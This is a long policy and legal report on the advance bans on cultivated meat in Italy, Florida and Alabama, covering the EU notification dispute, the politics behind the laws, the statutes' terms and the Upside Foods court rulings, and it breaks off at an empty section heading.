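# The bans on cultivated meat in Italy, Florida and Alabama as cases of banning a technology in advance

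## Cultivated meat and Italy's ban of 2023

Producers grow cultivated meat, also called cultured or lab-grown meat, from animal cells in a tank, without raising and slaughtering an animal. In December 2023 Italy became the first country to outlaw it, and in May 2024 the US states of Florida and Alabama did the same. When the three laws passed, almost nobody could buy the product, and in Italy nobody could buy it legally. The laws are therefore advance bans, meaning bans that a legislature passes before a product is on general sale in its territory. They are of some interest outside food policy because certain proposals for governing AI would also forbid systems that nobody has built yet.

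### How producers make it, and why it costs so much

Production starts with a small tissue sample from a living animal or frozen cells from a company's cell bank. Technicians pick out cells that can still divide and turn into muscle or fat, usually stem cells, and put them in a growth medium of water, sugar, salts, amino acids, vitamins and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to multiply. As the cells multiply, technicians move them from flasks into a bioreactor, a steel tank that keeps temperature, oxygen and acidity steady. After some weeks, the producer changes the medium so that the cells stop dividing and mature. Workers then drain the tank, rinse the harvested cells and, for most products, mix them with plant ingredients. The result resembles mince or a nugget. A steak is much harder to make because cells deep inside a thick piece of tissue die without blood vessels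 to feed them.

The first burger made this way was presented in London on 5 August 2013. Fondazione Veronesi (2019) describes how Mark Post's group at Maastricht University took stem cells from a cow, grew them in a medium that consisted mostly of fetal bovine serum, and combined the strips of muscle with plant ingredients and flavourings. The serum comes from the blood of unborn calves, which conflicts with the product's selling point that no animal has to die. Some companies have since found ways to do without it. One is the Dutch firm Meatable, which quickly turns a more versatile kind of stem cell into muscle and fat, according to Grilli's doctoral thesis in law at the University of Parma, *Novel Foods tra food safety, food security e sostenibilità alimentare*.

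Cost is still the main obstacle, and much of it comes from the biology. Cells in a tank have no immune system, and they divide about once a day, while many bacteria double in under an hour. Bacteria that get in will outgrow the cells and ruin the batch, so producers have to meet standards of sterility closer to a drug factory's than a slaughterhouse's. Growth factors are expensive because their usual buyers are medical laboratories, which need only tiny amounts. Bigger tanks would spread these costs over more meat, but stirring hard enough to carry oxygen through a large tank can damage the cells, and their own waste slows their growth as they crowd together.

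Companies also learn little from each other. Private investors pay for most of the research and firms guard the results as trade secrets, so they repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere, as Grilli notes. Money alone is not enough either, as Rossi (2026) shows in *Carne coltivata* with the example of Believer Meats, which raised $387 million and built the world's largest cultivated meat plant, in the United States, but never started production there.

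### Where it was on sale, and what EU law already required

When the Italian parliament took its final vote on the ban, cultivated meat was on sale only in Singapore and the United States. Singapore's food regulator gave the first approval in December 2020, for a cultivated chicken product from the American company Eat Just, and a restaurant there began serving it the same month. In June 2023 the US Department of Agriculture cleared two producers, Upside Foods and Eat Just's subsidiary Good Meat. Each supplied small quantities of chicken to a single restaurant, one in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

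The European Union had no market for cultivated meat because Regulation 2015/2283 already prohibited putting any "novel food" on the market without authorisation. A novel food is one that people in the Union did not eat to a significant degree before May 1997. The producer applies to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risk, and the Commission proposes authorisation if the food proves safe. Once the food is authorised, a company may sell it in every member state.

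In mid-2023, while the Italian bill was before parliament, EFSA had not received any applications for cultivated meat, according to the Italian animal-rights association LAV. The first, for a cultivated foie gras, arrived in July 2024. Italy therefore banned a product that was not yet legal to sell and that no company had applied to sell. Spoto (2025) notes in *Il principio di precauzione e la corretta qualificazione degli alimenti* that even without the Italian law, the product could not be sold until the EU authorised it.

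### From a farmers' petition to a law

The campaign began with Coldiretti, Italy's largest farmers' association. According to QdNapoli's *Tanta carne a cuocere ma poca sostanza* (2024), Coldiretti launched a petition in November 2022 against letting cell-based products onto the market, and a government bill followed a few months later. Giorgia Meloni's right-wing coalition had taken office in October 2022 and had added "food sovereignty" to the name of the agriculture ministry. The new agriculture minister, Francesco Lollobrigida, and the health minister, Orazio Schillaci, submitted the bill to the Senate on 7 April 2023.

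Some observers linked the law to the farmers' lobby, though a petition followed by a bill does not prove that the lobby wrote the policy. Luca (2024), in *Cultured meat, Brussels belies Italy*, called the law a move "to please the Italian agribusiness lobby". The interest of livestock farmers, with whom the new product would compete, is visible in the law's stated aims, which include protecting Italy's agri-food heritage as well as human health.

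Lollobrigida's health argument was based on possible harm. At a meeting of EU farm ministers, the minister told reporters that cultivated meat was a potential danger to Europe, "perhaps" to health, "perhaps" to the environment and "perhaps" on ethical grounds. Fratelli d'Italia, the minister's party, published the remarks as *La carne coltivata è un potenziale pericolo*. Lollobrigida was discussing a document that Italy had signed with Austria, France and other states to ask for more scientific information. Unknown risks can be a coherent reason to restrict a product, but they support a ban only until someone does the safety assessment, and the bill had no end date.

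Other supporters cared less about toxicology. According to a hostile account in AgroNotizie (2023), Massimiliano Romeo of the League, a coalition party, dismissed the product in the Senate debate as the latest green gimmick of world finance and mocked the word "cultivated" as a way to make the public accept it more easily. Government politicians preferred "synthetic meat", but the law uses neither term and refers to food from cell cultures.

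Writing on the blog of Beppe Grillo, the co-founder of the Five Star Movement, Bella and Caramiello called the bill anti-scientific and accused the majority of misusing the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before the science is settled. LAV argued that if scientific uncertainty justified the measure, an EFSA assessment could remove both the uncertainty and the justification. Antonella Forattini of the centre-left Democratic Party said the majority knew the EU would reject the law, but that the rejection would take time and the coalition could benefit politically in the meantime, according to Deputati PD, the party's group in the Chamber of Deputies. She called this "legislative populism".

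The Senate passed the bill on 19 July 2023. The Chamber gave final approval on 16 November by 159 votes to 53, with 34 abstentions, as Business24's *Arriva il divieto di produzione e vendita della carne coltivata* reported that day.

### What Law 172/2023 forbids

*Disposizioni in materia di divieto di produzione e di immissione sul mercato* (2023), published in Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, has seven articles. Article 2 forbids food and feed businesses to use, sell, hold for sale, import, produce for export, serve, distribute or promote for eating any food or feed made from cell or tissue cultures of vertebrate animals. The ban covers cultivated fish, since fish are vertebrates, and pet food made from such cultures.

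Much of the Italian ban duplicates the EU's novel food regulation, but some of it goes further. The regulation covers what companies place on the EU market, while the Italian law also stops a factory in Italy from producing for Singapore. More important, the law has no exception for products that the EU may authorise later. *Carne coltivata e carne vegetale quale futuro sulle tavole italiane* (Legance, 2024) stresses that the import ban extends to goods from other EU countries, which makes it a rare exception to the free movement of goods within the EU. In practice, the law changed little in 2023 and was aimed at the time when the EU authorises cultivated meat.

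The penalties are administrative, unless the conduct is also a crime under some other law:

| Penalty | Terms under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Fine | €10,000 to €60,000, or up to 10% of the last year's turnover where that is more than €60,000, with a ceiling of €150,000 |
| Confiscation | The illegal product |
| Loss of public money | No grants, loans or subsidies from Italian public bodies or the EU for one to three years |
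| Closure | The production plant shuts for the same period |

The fine is small for a large company, but closure of the plant and the loss of subsidies would hurt far more. The same penalties apply to anyone, including investors, who has "financed, promoted or facilitated in any way" the forbidden conduct.

The law has no clause on research. Article 2 binds food and feed businesses and concerns products for eating, so a university laboratory that grows muscle cells does not breach it. Bella and Caramiello nevertheless described the law as a ban on research "in effect". That overstates what the text prohibits, but the law could plausibly discourage research, because fewer people will pay for research into a product that they could not make or serve in the country. It is less clear whether the law bans tastings. The Netherlands allows companies to hold them under a code of practice from July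 2023, before any EU authorisation, but a food business that did the same in Italy would probably be "serving" the product.

Article 3 forbids makers of products whose protein comes only from plants to use names that refer to meat, to animal species or anatomy, or to the butcher's and fishmonger's trades, such as "steak" and "salami". The agriculture minister was to issue a list of misleading names within sixty days of the law's entry into force, by mid-February 2024, but did not. In July 2025 LAV (2025) complained that Lollobrigida had never published the implementing decree and that the law had remained unapplied. LAV campaigns against the rule, but whether the decree was published is easy to check. GFI Europe's *Italian Government ‘open’ to reconsidering ban on meaty terms* had welcomed the ministry's willingness to revise the provision. GFI Europe is the European arm of the Good Food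 Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat.

EU decisions have since overtaken Italy's rule on food names. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a French case that a member state may give a food a legal name but may not otherwise stop producers from using common descriptive terms for plant products. An Italian Senate paper acknowledged that the judgment could affect the Italian rule. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved an EU-wide list of reserved words, including "steak", "bacon" and "chicken", that producers may not use for plant-based or cell-grown products. The term "veggie burger" is still allowed, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Alimentare* reported. According to Zazoom's *Carne coltivata* (2026), the fact-checkers of Pagella Politica corrected Lollobrigida on what this meant, pointing out that the EU had restricted what companies may call cultivated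 meat but had not banned them from producing it.

### The TRIS dispute

A member state that wants to adopt a technical rule affecting trade in goods must first send the draft to the Commission, so that trade barriers can be caught before they become law. The procedure is known as TRIS, after the database it uses, the Technical Regulation Information System. The member state must then wait at least three months, called the standstill period, while the Commission and the other member states read the draft. If one of them files a "detailed opinion", a formal objection that the rule would obstruct the single market, the wait is extended by another three months.

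Italy notified the European Commission of its bill on 27 July 2023, eight days after the Senate vote, and the standstill was due to end on 30 October. According to the Commission's register entry, *Disposizioni in materia di divieto di produzione e di immissione sul mercato* (2023), the government had decided to act at national level as a precaution, to protect health and cultural heritage, because there was no specific European legislation. European trade associations disputed this reasoning because the novel food regulation is specific European legislation.

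By mid-October the government had withdrawn the notification, and the ministry promised to notify again once parliament had approved the bill. L'Indipendente's *Carne sintetica il governo italiano fa retromarcia e non si oppone più* (2023) suspected that the aim was to avoid an official rejection. The government said that amendments might still change the text, but none did. Both houses must pass identical wording, and the Chamber's vote in November was final, so the text was the one the Senate had passed in July. The dates also fit the suspicion. Without an objection, the standstill would have ended more than two weeks before the Chamber voted. Italy therefore stood to lose time only if somebody filed a detailed opinion, which would have extended the standstill to the end of January 2024.

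President Sergio Mattarella signed the law on 1 December. The announcement, in Consulta Online's *Il Presidente Mattarella ha promulgato il ddl sulle carni coltivate* (2023), mentions a letter in which the government promised to comply with any observations the Commission might make. On the same day the official journal published the law, and Italy notified it a second time as a draft, although it was already law. The new standstill ran to 4 March 2024, according to the European Commission's second register entry under the same title (2023), but the law took effect on 16 December.

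Lithuania still objected, in a detailed opinion that reached the Commission on 23 January 2024 and extended the standstill to 4 June. The Commission circulated it in German as *Weiterverbreitung einer von einem Mitgliedstaat (Lithuania) empfangenen ausführlichen Stellungnahme* (2024). Lithuania argued that the ban restricts the free movement of goods, and that a state must show with evidence that such a restriction is necessary and that no milder measure would work. In Lithuania's view, Italy's impact assessment showed neither. Lithuania also argued that the ban does not meet the conditions of its own legal basis, Article 7 of the EU's general food law, which permits *provisional* measures that the authorities review within a reasonable time. The Italian law has no review date and no expiry. A moratorium, a ban that lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, would have answered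 at least that part of the objection.

The European Commission did not consider these arguments. On 29 January it closed the procedure on the ground that Italy had adopted the text before the standstill period ended. In its notice, *Premature closure of the notification procedure* (2024), the Commission asked Italy to report what it would do next "in the light of the Court of Justice relevant case law" and said it had no further remarks at that stage.

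On 1 February, Minister Lollobrigida said the closure definitively established that the law was compatible with the single market and that no infringement procedure would follow. A Commission spokeswoman, Johanna Bernsel, contradicted him the next day. Luca reported her explanation that the closure was procedural and that the Commission had no comments on the substance, which meant it had neither cleared nor condemned the ban.

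### Why a court could ignore the law, and why none has

The case law goes back to *CIA Security* (1996), a Belgian dispute about alarm systems in which the Court of Justice held that a state cannot enforce a technical rule against anyone if it failed to notify the rule first. In *Unilever Italia* (2000), the Court extended this to rules that a state notifies but adopts before the required standstill period ends. In that Italian case, a buyer had refused to pay for a delivery of olive oil because the labels did not follow a new law on origin. Italy had passed the law during the standstill, so the Court told the national judge to disregard it.

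The ban on cultivated meat has the same defect. A company fined under Article 5 could go to court and point to the dates, and the judge would have to set the law aside without considering whether cultivated meat is dangerous. Grilli concludes that the law is formally in force but cannot bind businesses. GFI Europe's *Is Italy’s cultivated meat ban unenforceable?* (2024) reached a similar view more cautiously. GFI Europe has an interest in the answer, but the precedents are clear enough to support the conclusion on their own. Italy could fix the defect by notifying the text again, waiting, and re-enacting it, but that would invite a ruling on the ban's substance, which Italy has so far avoided.

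No Italian court is known to have ruled on any of this. Somebody would first have to break the law and be penalised, and there is little reason to do that while the EU has not authorised any cultivated meat for sale. Even if the defect makes the law unenforceable, the law stays on the books, and a company deciding where to build a plant may prefer a country where it does not need to win a lawsuit first.

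If the EU authorised a cultivated meat product, the Italian law would be blocking a food that EFSA had found safe. Grilli expects that the Commission could then take Italy to the Court of Justice, and that Italy would need specific new evidence of a health risk to defend itself. When Hungary notified the Commission of a similar ban in 2024 and waited for its response, the Commission called the ban unjustified and disproportionate. The Dutch company Mosa Meat applied in January 2025 for EU authorisation of an ingredient made from cultivated beef fat.

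Three years after the law was adopted, there is no sign that parliament has repealed or amended it, and Coldiretti is still campaigning. In October 2026 Coldiretti publicised a study from the Università Cattolica. Sky TG24's *Cibi di laboratorio, Aletheia* (2026) reported that the study found tiny yields, exorbitant costs and a larger environmental footprint than that of livestock. The study's data were not public, according to Zazoom's *Sulla carne coltivata la politica arriva prima della scienza* (2026). The study was presented at the agriculture ministry, where, according to il Giornale's *Cibi prodotti in laboratorio, lo studio della Cattolica* (2026), Antonio Gasbarrini argued that it would be very hard to know whether such foods are safe without compulsory clinical and pre-clinical trials.

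## Florida and Alabama ban it in 2024

Florida and Alabama banned a product that the federal government had cleared, whereas Italy banned one that EU law already kept off the market. From June 2023 Upside Foods and Good Meat could legally sell their cultivated chicken across the United States, but neither sold any in Florida or Alabama, and the two restaurants that served it elsewhere soon stopped. By the end of May 2024, when both governors had signed their bans, no shop or restaurant in the country offered the chicken, as Durbin reported in *Lab-grown meat isn’t on grocery store shelves yet* (2024).

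### What the federal agencies had reviewed

Two federal agencies regulate cultivated meat under a 2019 agreement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines how a company collects and grows the cells. For livestock and poultry, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) takes over when the cells are harvested. It inspects the plant and approves the label, as it does for ordinary meat.

The FDA finished its review of Upside's chicken in November 2022 and of Good Meat's in March 2023. In both notices, FDA (2022) and FDA (2023), the agency said it had "no further questions at this time about the firm's safety conclusion". The company supplies the data and draws the conclusion, and the FDA looks for faults in it. Quality Assurance Magazine's *FDA Completes Second Pre-Market Consultation for Human Food Made Using Animal Cell* includes the agency's statement that this voluntary consultation "is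 not an approval process".

The USDA took the binding step on 21 June 2023. It issued "grants of inspection", which allow a plant to operate under federal inspectors, to Upside, Good Meat and a manufacturer affiliated with Good Meat, according to Food Quality & Safety's *USDA Approves Cultivated Chicken Products for Sale in U.S*. It also approved labels with the words "cell-cultivated chicken". The agencies had therefore cleared only two companies' chicken. A company that wanted to sell cultivated beef would still have to go through both agencies.

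### What the two statutes forbid

Florida's ban fills two of the fifty sections of an agriculture bill, SB 1084, which also covers electric car chargers, pest control licences and the harvesting of saw palmetto berries. Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on 1 May 2024. Alabama's SB 23 deals only with cultivated food, and Governor Kay Ivey signed it on 7 May. The main terms stand in the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2024-137* (2024) and the Alabama Legislature's *SB23 Enrolled* (2024):

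| | Florida | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 May 2024 | 1 October 2024 |
| Product | Any meat or food product from cultured animal cells | Any food product from cultured animal cells |
| Forbidden acts | Manufacturing for sale, selling, holding or offering for sale, distributing | The same, but all manufacturing |
| Crime | Second-degree misdemeanor, if the person acts knowingly: up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine | Class C misdemeanor: up to three months in jail and a $500 fine |
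| Sanctions on businesses | Disciplinary action, immediate stop-sale order, possible loss of licence for a time after a conviction | Disciplinary action, possible suspension or loss of food permit after a conviction |
| Research | No separate clause | Exempt if a government body or university does it, or a formal partner of one |

The two sections of Florida's SB 1084 on cultivated meat took effect as soon as DeSantis signed the bill. Many reports instead gave 1 July, the date the bill generally took effect. The jail term and fine come from Florida's ordinary rules for minor crimes, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2024). The fines in Florida and Alabama are much smaller than Italy's maximum of €150,000, but a shopkeeper in either state could go to jail, while Italy's penalties are administrative. In both states, one employee's conviction puts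 the whole business's licence or permit at risk. Neither statute makes it a crime to buy or eat cultivated meat.

Alabama businesses also face civil penalties. SB 23 sets no amounts, and the published figures differ. Food Safety Magazine reported $100 to $1,000 for foodservice establishments. Agri Marketing, citing the bill's fiscal note, reported $100 to $10,000 for "food sales establishments". Both could be right, since the act puts food sales establishments under the agriculture department and other food establishments under the health department.

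Alabama's legislators broadened their bill before they passed it. The Alabama Legislature's *SB23 Introduced* (2024) covered "cultivated meat", defined as any meat or meat food product from cultured animal cells. The final text covers any "cultivated food product", meaning any food from such cells. This wording rules out two arguments that companies might have made under the original: that cultivated salmon is fish and not meat, and that a little cultivated fat does not make a plant-based sausage a meat product.

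The other change was a research exemption. Legislators added it after NASA objected that the bill would stop the agency from exploring cultivated meat as food for space travel, according to Food Safety Magazine. Florida's ban changed in a similar way. An earlier version, the Senate's *SB 586* (2024), prohibited all manufacture and did not require that the offender act knowingly. A House committee then backed an amendment to protect research, and one of its members, Thad Altman, pointed to the biotech work on Florida's Space Coast, according to The Capitolist's *Ban on lab-grown meat advances with changes*.

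The final Florida statute forbids manufacture only when it is "for sale", so a start-up there may grow meat for its own experiments. Alabama's research exemption is narrower, since a start-up needs a formal agreement with a university or a public body. Start-ups cannot sell the meat in either state, so Tina Polsky, a Democratic state senator in Florida, doubted that companies would come there to do research (Florida Politics, *Senate passes ban on sale of cultivate meat*).

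### Farmers, health and the "global elite"

Supporters were open about wanting to protect farmers. Florida Politics reported that DeSantis signed the bill in a rural county next to a sign that read "Save Our Beef", and compared cultivated meat to citrus greening, a disease that has devastated Florida's orange groves. Wilton Simpson, the state's agriculture commissioner, had called for the ban. "We must protect our incredible farmers and the integrity of American agriculture," he said in *Governor DeSantis Signs Legislation to Keep Lab-Grown Meat Out of Florida* (Florida Governor's Office, 2024). Jay Collins, the Republican state senator who sponsored the bill, told Durbin that Florida's livestock and fishing businesses were "a billion-dollar industry".

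Collins was about right on the industry's size. Florida's farms reported $7.4 billion in sales in 2020, and cattle, poultry and other livestock made up 12.8% of that, or roughly $950 million, according to WUFT (2024). Beef cattle take up nearly half of the state's farmland. But the industry's size doesn't show that cultivated meat threatened it. American red meat production was holding steady, and David Kaplan, who runs a research centre on cultivated meat at Tufts University, said in Scientific American's *Florida’s Beef with Lab-Grown Meat Is Evidence-Free* that nobody in the field had yet reached the scale that supermarkets need.

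Jack Williams, the Republican state senator behind Alabama's bill, objected on health grounds. He wrote to Durbin that "we have no idea what is in this stuff" or what it would do to the people who ate it. He was wrong about the contents of the two products on which the FDA had completed consultations, because the companies had to describe their cells, ingredients and process. His concern about the effects is harder to dismiss, because nobody had eaten cultivated chicken long enough for anyone to measure the long-term effects. Danny Alvarez, who carried the bill in Florida's House, made the same point to a committee, saying that "Florida is closed for experimentation on our citizens" and that less than a year had passed since the federal clearance.

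However, no new food could meet that standard on its first day of sale. A moratorium would address the worry about time, and Florida's senators considered a proposal to let the ban lapse after five years. The majority voted it down. "We need more time than five years," Collins said. Collins may have been right about how long the science would take, but legislators neither set a longer period nor named any evidence that would end the ban. Federal inspectors already kept unreviewed cultivated beef, pork and chicken off the market, so for those meats the state bans in practice exclude products that have passed the federal checks. Supporters have a better case on seafood, since the FDA alone oversees most of it and the consultation is voluntary.

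DeSantis also said Florida was fighting a plan by the "global elite" to make the world eat "meat grown in a petri dish or bugs", though the federal clearances do not require anyone to eat cultivated meat. The Governor's Office named the World Economic Forum, the foundation that brings business and political leaders together in Davos. In 2021 the Forum had made the milder suggestion that insects might help to feed a growing population more sustainably, as Gerut (2024) noted.

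The suspicion had some basis. Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund had put $60 million into developing cultivated meat, according to Gerut, and Bill Gates had invested in Upside. Months later, Collins still said that Floridians would "not be lectured by billionaires like Bill Gates", in the Florida Senate's *Dec 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Yet Upside's investors also included Tyson Foods and Cargill, two of the largest meat companies in the country, CBS News reported. DeSantis's appeal to freedom was also awkward in a speech about a ban. He accused elites of "imposing restrictions on freedoms for everyday people", and Pepin Andrew Tuma of the Good Food Institute answered that the politicians were the ones "trampling on consumer choice". Both remarks are in Fortune (2024).

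Some of the opposition was distaste. Williams told Alabama Daily News (*Senate passes ban of lab-grown meat*) that "anything that is artificial" caught his attention, and a Florida representative called the product an "affront to nature". Matti Wilks, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, found in a 2020 study that people's sense of cultivated meat as unnatural comes more from disgust and fear than from reasoning, according to Scientific American. That feeling is a legitimate reason not to eat cultivated meat, but a poor reason to stop other people from eating it.

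### Did the meat industry want the bans?

The simple explanation is that established producers got the state to shut out a rival, and there is good evidence for it. The leaders of the Florida and Alabama cattlemen's associations stood beside the governors at the signings. Williams raises cattle and was planning to run for state agriculture commissioner. Alabama's commissioner at the time, Rick Pate, spoke for the bill and said, "We want to be supportive of our cattlemen."

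At the national level, however, the industry opposed the bans. The Meat Institute represents packers and processors, including Tyson and JBS, and says its members account for more than 95% of American output of beef, pork, lamb, veal, turkey and processed meat. Its *Opposition to SB 23* (2024), a letter from general counsel Mark Dopp to Ivey and the leaders of Alabama's legislature, called the bill bad policy and argued that federal meat law overrides it. Dopp sent Florida's leaders a similar letter. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association also opposed outright bans. "We're not afraid of competing with these products in the marketplace," its director of government affairs told Durbin. When the USDA cleared the first products, the president of the National Chicken Council had asked for proper regulation, inspection and labels, according to the NCC Washington Report's *USDA Approves Two Cell-Cultured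 Meat Products for Sale in the U.S* (2023).

Large meatpackers and ranchers split partly because the packers could profit from cultivated meat. JBS was developing its own, and Tyson had invested in Upside. Packers can process and sell both cultivated and conventional meat, while ranchers who raise calves have nothing else to sell. Large packers also do business in every state and dislike rules that differ from state to state, whatever they think of cultivated meat.

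Many ranchers in Nebraska, the country's top beef-producing state, did not favour a ban, although that explanation implies they would. Governor Jim Pillen, one of the country's largest pork producers, pushed for a ban there in 2025 to protect farmers and ranchers. Dan Morgan, who ships Wagyu beef to all fifty states, invited cultivated meat companies to "jump into the pool" and compete (Beck, *Nebraska’s governor is pushing to ban lab-grown meat*, 2025). Jim Jenkins, who raises Angus cattle, said competition should be allowed "even if that threatens my business" (Flatwater Free Press, *People should be able to compete*).

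The state's farm organisations were more guarded than these two. Nebraska Cattlemen and the Nebraska Farm Bureau testified as neutral and asked for labels instead of a ban, according to the Nebraska Legislature. Brownfield Ag News' *Nebraska Ag Committee hears testimony on bill to ban lab grown protein* quotes the cattlemen's president-elect as saying a ban "would be necessary" if cultivated meat companies refused to meet the same labelling rules as beef producers. The state still enacted the ban.

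The cattle lobby helped to pass the bans in Florida and Alabama, but not all of the meat industry wanted them. Nebraska's ban also suggests that politicians did not need much lobbying. Myron Dorn, a cattle-raising senator who co-sponsored it, told Flatwater Free Press that he signed on less to ban the product than to show support for the livestock industry. Beck noticed that supporters' arguments shifted from protecting the industry to food safety within a few weeks, which makes it hard to believe that safety was their original motive.

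### Why it cost politicians so little

No shops in Florida or Alabama sold cultivated meat, so the bans didn't take away anything customers were used to buying. People who might have liked it in ten years' time did not yet know that they would. Enforcement cost almost nothing because there was nothing to seize, and politicians could show ranchers that they were on their side. Florida's bill passed the Senate 26 to 10 and, according to WUSF's *Bill that includes a ban on selling lab-grown meat passes the Florida* (2024), the House 86 to 27. The ban was part of a large agriculture package, so those votes are only a rough guide to what legislators thought of it. Alabama's Senate passed its single-issue bill without opposition.

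Most of those who lost out from the bans were based outside Florida and Alabama. The founders of Wildtype, a San Francisco company that makes cultivated salmon, travelled to both states to testify but did not change the outcome. In March, 38 biotech investors and hedge fund leaders warned Florida's lawmakers in a letter of economic damage, also without success. NASA and the universities, however, had laboratories and staff in these states, and legislators accommodated their research. This is a small sample, but it fits the idea that a technology is easiest to ban before anyone local depends on it.

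Even so, the politics carried some risk. Tennessee shelved a proposed ban after lawmakers objected that it would restrict consumers' choices. In Florida, Republican representative Jim Mooney tried to replace the ban with both a bar on imports of cultivated meat from China and other "foreign countries of concern" and labels showing where meat came from, according to Florida Politics' *Jim Mooney amendment aims to cut cultivated meat ban*. The law did not include his amendment.

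### Waiting, or leaving it to the market

The best argument for the bans is that they do little harm. Alabama has "plenty of cattle and chicken", as Williams put it, so nobody there will go hungry without cultivated meat. The federal reviews rely on data from the companies, and some effects of diet take years to appear. If people in other states eat the product first, Florida and Alabama can learn from the results without taking the risk. Restricting it later would be harder, because by then factory owners, employees and regular customers would fight the restriction. Ranching could also be difficult to bring back if cheap cultivated meat drove families to sell their land.

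This is a reasonable case for a pause but a much weaker one for a permanent ban, since learning from other states is only useful if somebody has to review the evidence and decide again. If the aim is for people to know what they are eating, labels do that. Alabama had already passed a law in 2019 against labelling lab-grown products as meat.

Free-market opponents of the bans start from the same doubts about the product. They argue that cultivated meat will fail without a ban if it is expensive and unappetising, and that if it is good and cheap, a ban keeps it from people who want it and benefits producers who would have lost customers. Reason's *Alabama Governor Signs Bill Banning Lab-Grown Meat* likewise argued that the bans protect ranchers and farmers but not consumers. Justin Kolbeck of Wildtype told Florida's legislators that the United States imports most of its seafood and that a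 ban would "create Chinese jobs at the expense of small businesses like mine". Kolbeck had an obvious interest, and one state's ban would hardly decide where a global industry settles, though bans in several large states might.

The Meat Institute raised the objection most likely to trouble ranchers. California and Massachusetts already restrict the sale of some meat according to how farmers house their animals. Dopp warned that bans like Alabama's would encourage more such laws, and that a city or state could ban or tax ordinary meat "in the name of climate change" or over health fears, whether or not the science supported it. DeSantis had defended Florida's ban as protection against people who want to end cattle farming for the sake of the climate, but Dopp thought it gave those people a precedent.

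## Court rulings, later bans and the effect on the industry

Upside Foods sued Florida in August 2024, a little over three months after DeSantis signed the ban. The company has so far lost its argument that federal law overrides the ban. Its second argument, that Florida is illegally protecting its farmers from out-of-state competitors, is still before the trial court.

### The suit against Florida

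Upside planned to sell its chicken in Florida but not to make it there. Judge Brasher (2026) recounted in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* that the company had held a tasting in Miami, had talked to a local chef who wanted to serve the product, and had said it was planning two more tastings. The world's largest full-service restaurant company also has its headquarters in Florida, so the ban restricted Upside's access to more than the state's diners.

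In its complaint, Upside first argued federal preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. The Poultry Products Inspection Act of 1957 sets national standards for poultry and stops states from adding their own rules on certain subjects, and Upside said that Florida's ban was such a rule. Its second argument relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have drawn from the Constitution. It bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or unduly burdening it.

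Upside asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the ban while the case went on. Mark Walker, the chief judge of the federal district court in northern Florida, refused on 11 October 2024 because he thought Upside's preemption argument was likely to fail. The Institute for Justice (2024), the libertarian law firm that represents Upside, stressed that the ruling did not settle the case.

On 25 April 2025 Walker dismissed four of the five counts in the amended complaint, according to DTN's *Florida Lab-Meat Ban Case Continues* (2025). All four were versions of the preemption argument, so the defeat was narrower than it sounds. Walker held that private companies could not sue to enforce the poultry act and that the act did not override the ban anyway. The fifth count survived because Upside had "plausibly alleged" that the ban discriminates in effect against interstate commerce, as Jakob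 Christopherson of the National Agricultural Law Center reported. This is a low bar, because at this stage a judge takes the company's factual claims as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

### Why a state may forbid what it may not regulate

On 23 March 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Alabama and Georgia, ruled on Walker's refusal of the injunction. Florida argued that Upside had no right to bring the preemption claim. Brasher, who wrote the opinion, disagreed, reasoning that a company that could use federal law as a defence if the state prosecuted it does not have to wait for the prosecution before suing. Other companies can use this part of the ruling, but Upside lost on the substance of its claim.

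The poultry act bars states from adding requirements "with respect to premises, facilities and operations" of a federally inspected plant. Brasher took these words to mean a physical site and the work done there, and "with respect to" to require a direct connection. Upside objected that a sales ban could force a plant to close, but Brasher considered that only an indirect effect. If such effects counted, almost any state law that reduced poultry sales would be invalid, yet the act expressly leaves states some room to legislate.

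The act also bars additional state "ingredient requirements". Upside argued that Florida had in effect prohibited one ingredient, cultivated chicken cells. Brasher replied that people do not use the word "ingredient" that way, since no recipe for fried chicken lists chicken cells. In the court's view, Florida had banned a finished product without regulating its ingredients.

This step is less secure for blended products. Florida's ban covers any food product made from cultured animal cells, and in a sausage made mostly of soy with some cultivated fat, the fat is an ingredient in the ordinary sense. The court didn't have to consider blended products, because the product before it was one that Upside's founder had compared to a boneless chicken cutlet.

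Earlier rulings supported Florida. Two other federal appeals courts had upheld state bans on horsemeat, and a third had upheld California's ban on foie gras from force-fed birds. Upside relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that dictated how slaughterhouses handled pigs that could not walk but left the sale of pork legal. Brasher wrote that Florida's law would look more like the pig law if it specified how Upside must harvest cells or what its tanks should be made of.

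Florida may therefore forbid cultivated chicken but may not regulate how an inspected plant makes it. The distinction makes sense because Congress wanted to spare plants from following fifty sets of state rules, and a plant can obey a sales ban by shipping its chicken elsewhere. But a legislature worried about a specific part of how companies grow the cells can't write a rule about it for inspected plants, so a ban becomes the legally safer choice. The act also limits state labelling rules, so the labels that Nebraska's farm organisations preferred may be easier to challenge in court than the ban their state enacted.

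Regulatory Oversight's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Against Preemption Challenge* (2026) warned companies that other states might take the decision as confirmation that they can design product bans to avoid preemption.

Brasher assumed, without deciding, that the poultry act covers cultivated chicken. Florida had argued that it does not, because the chicken was never part of a living bird. The ruling was also not a final judgment. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* treats the preemption claims as finished because Upside did not appeal their dismissal. But Brasher described that dismissal as not final, so Upside might still appeal once the whole case ends, though the court has already answered the preemption question in a published opinion.

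### The protectionism claim, in Florida and Texas

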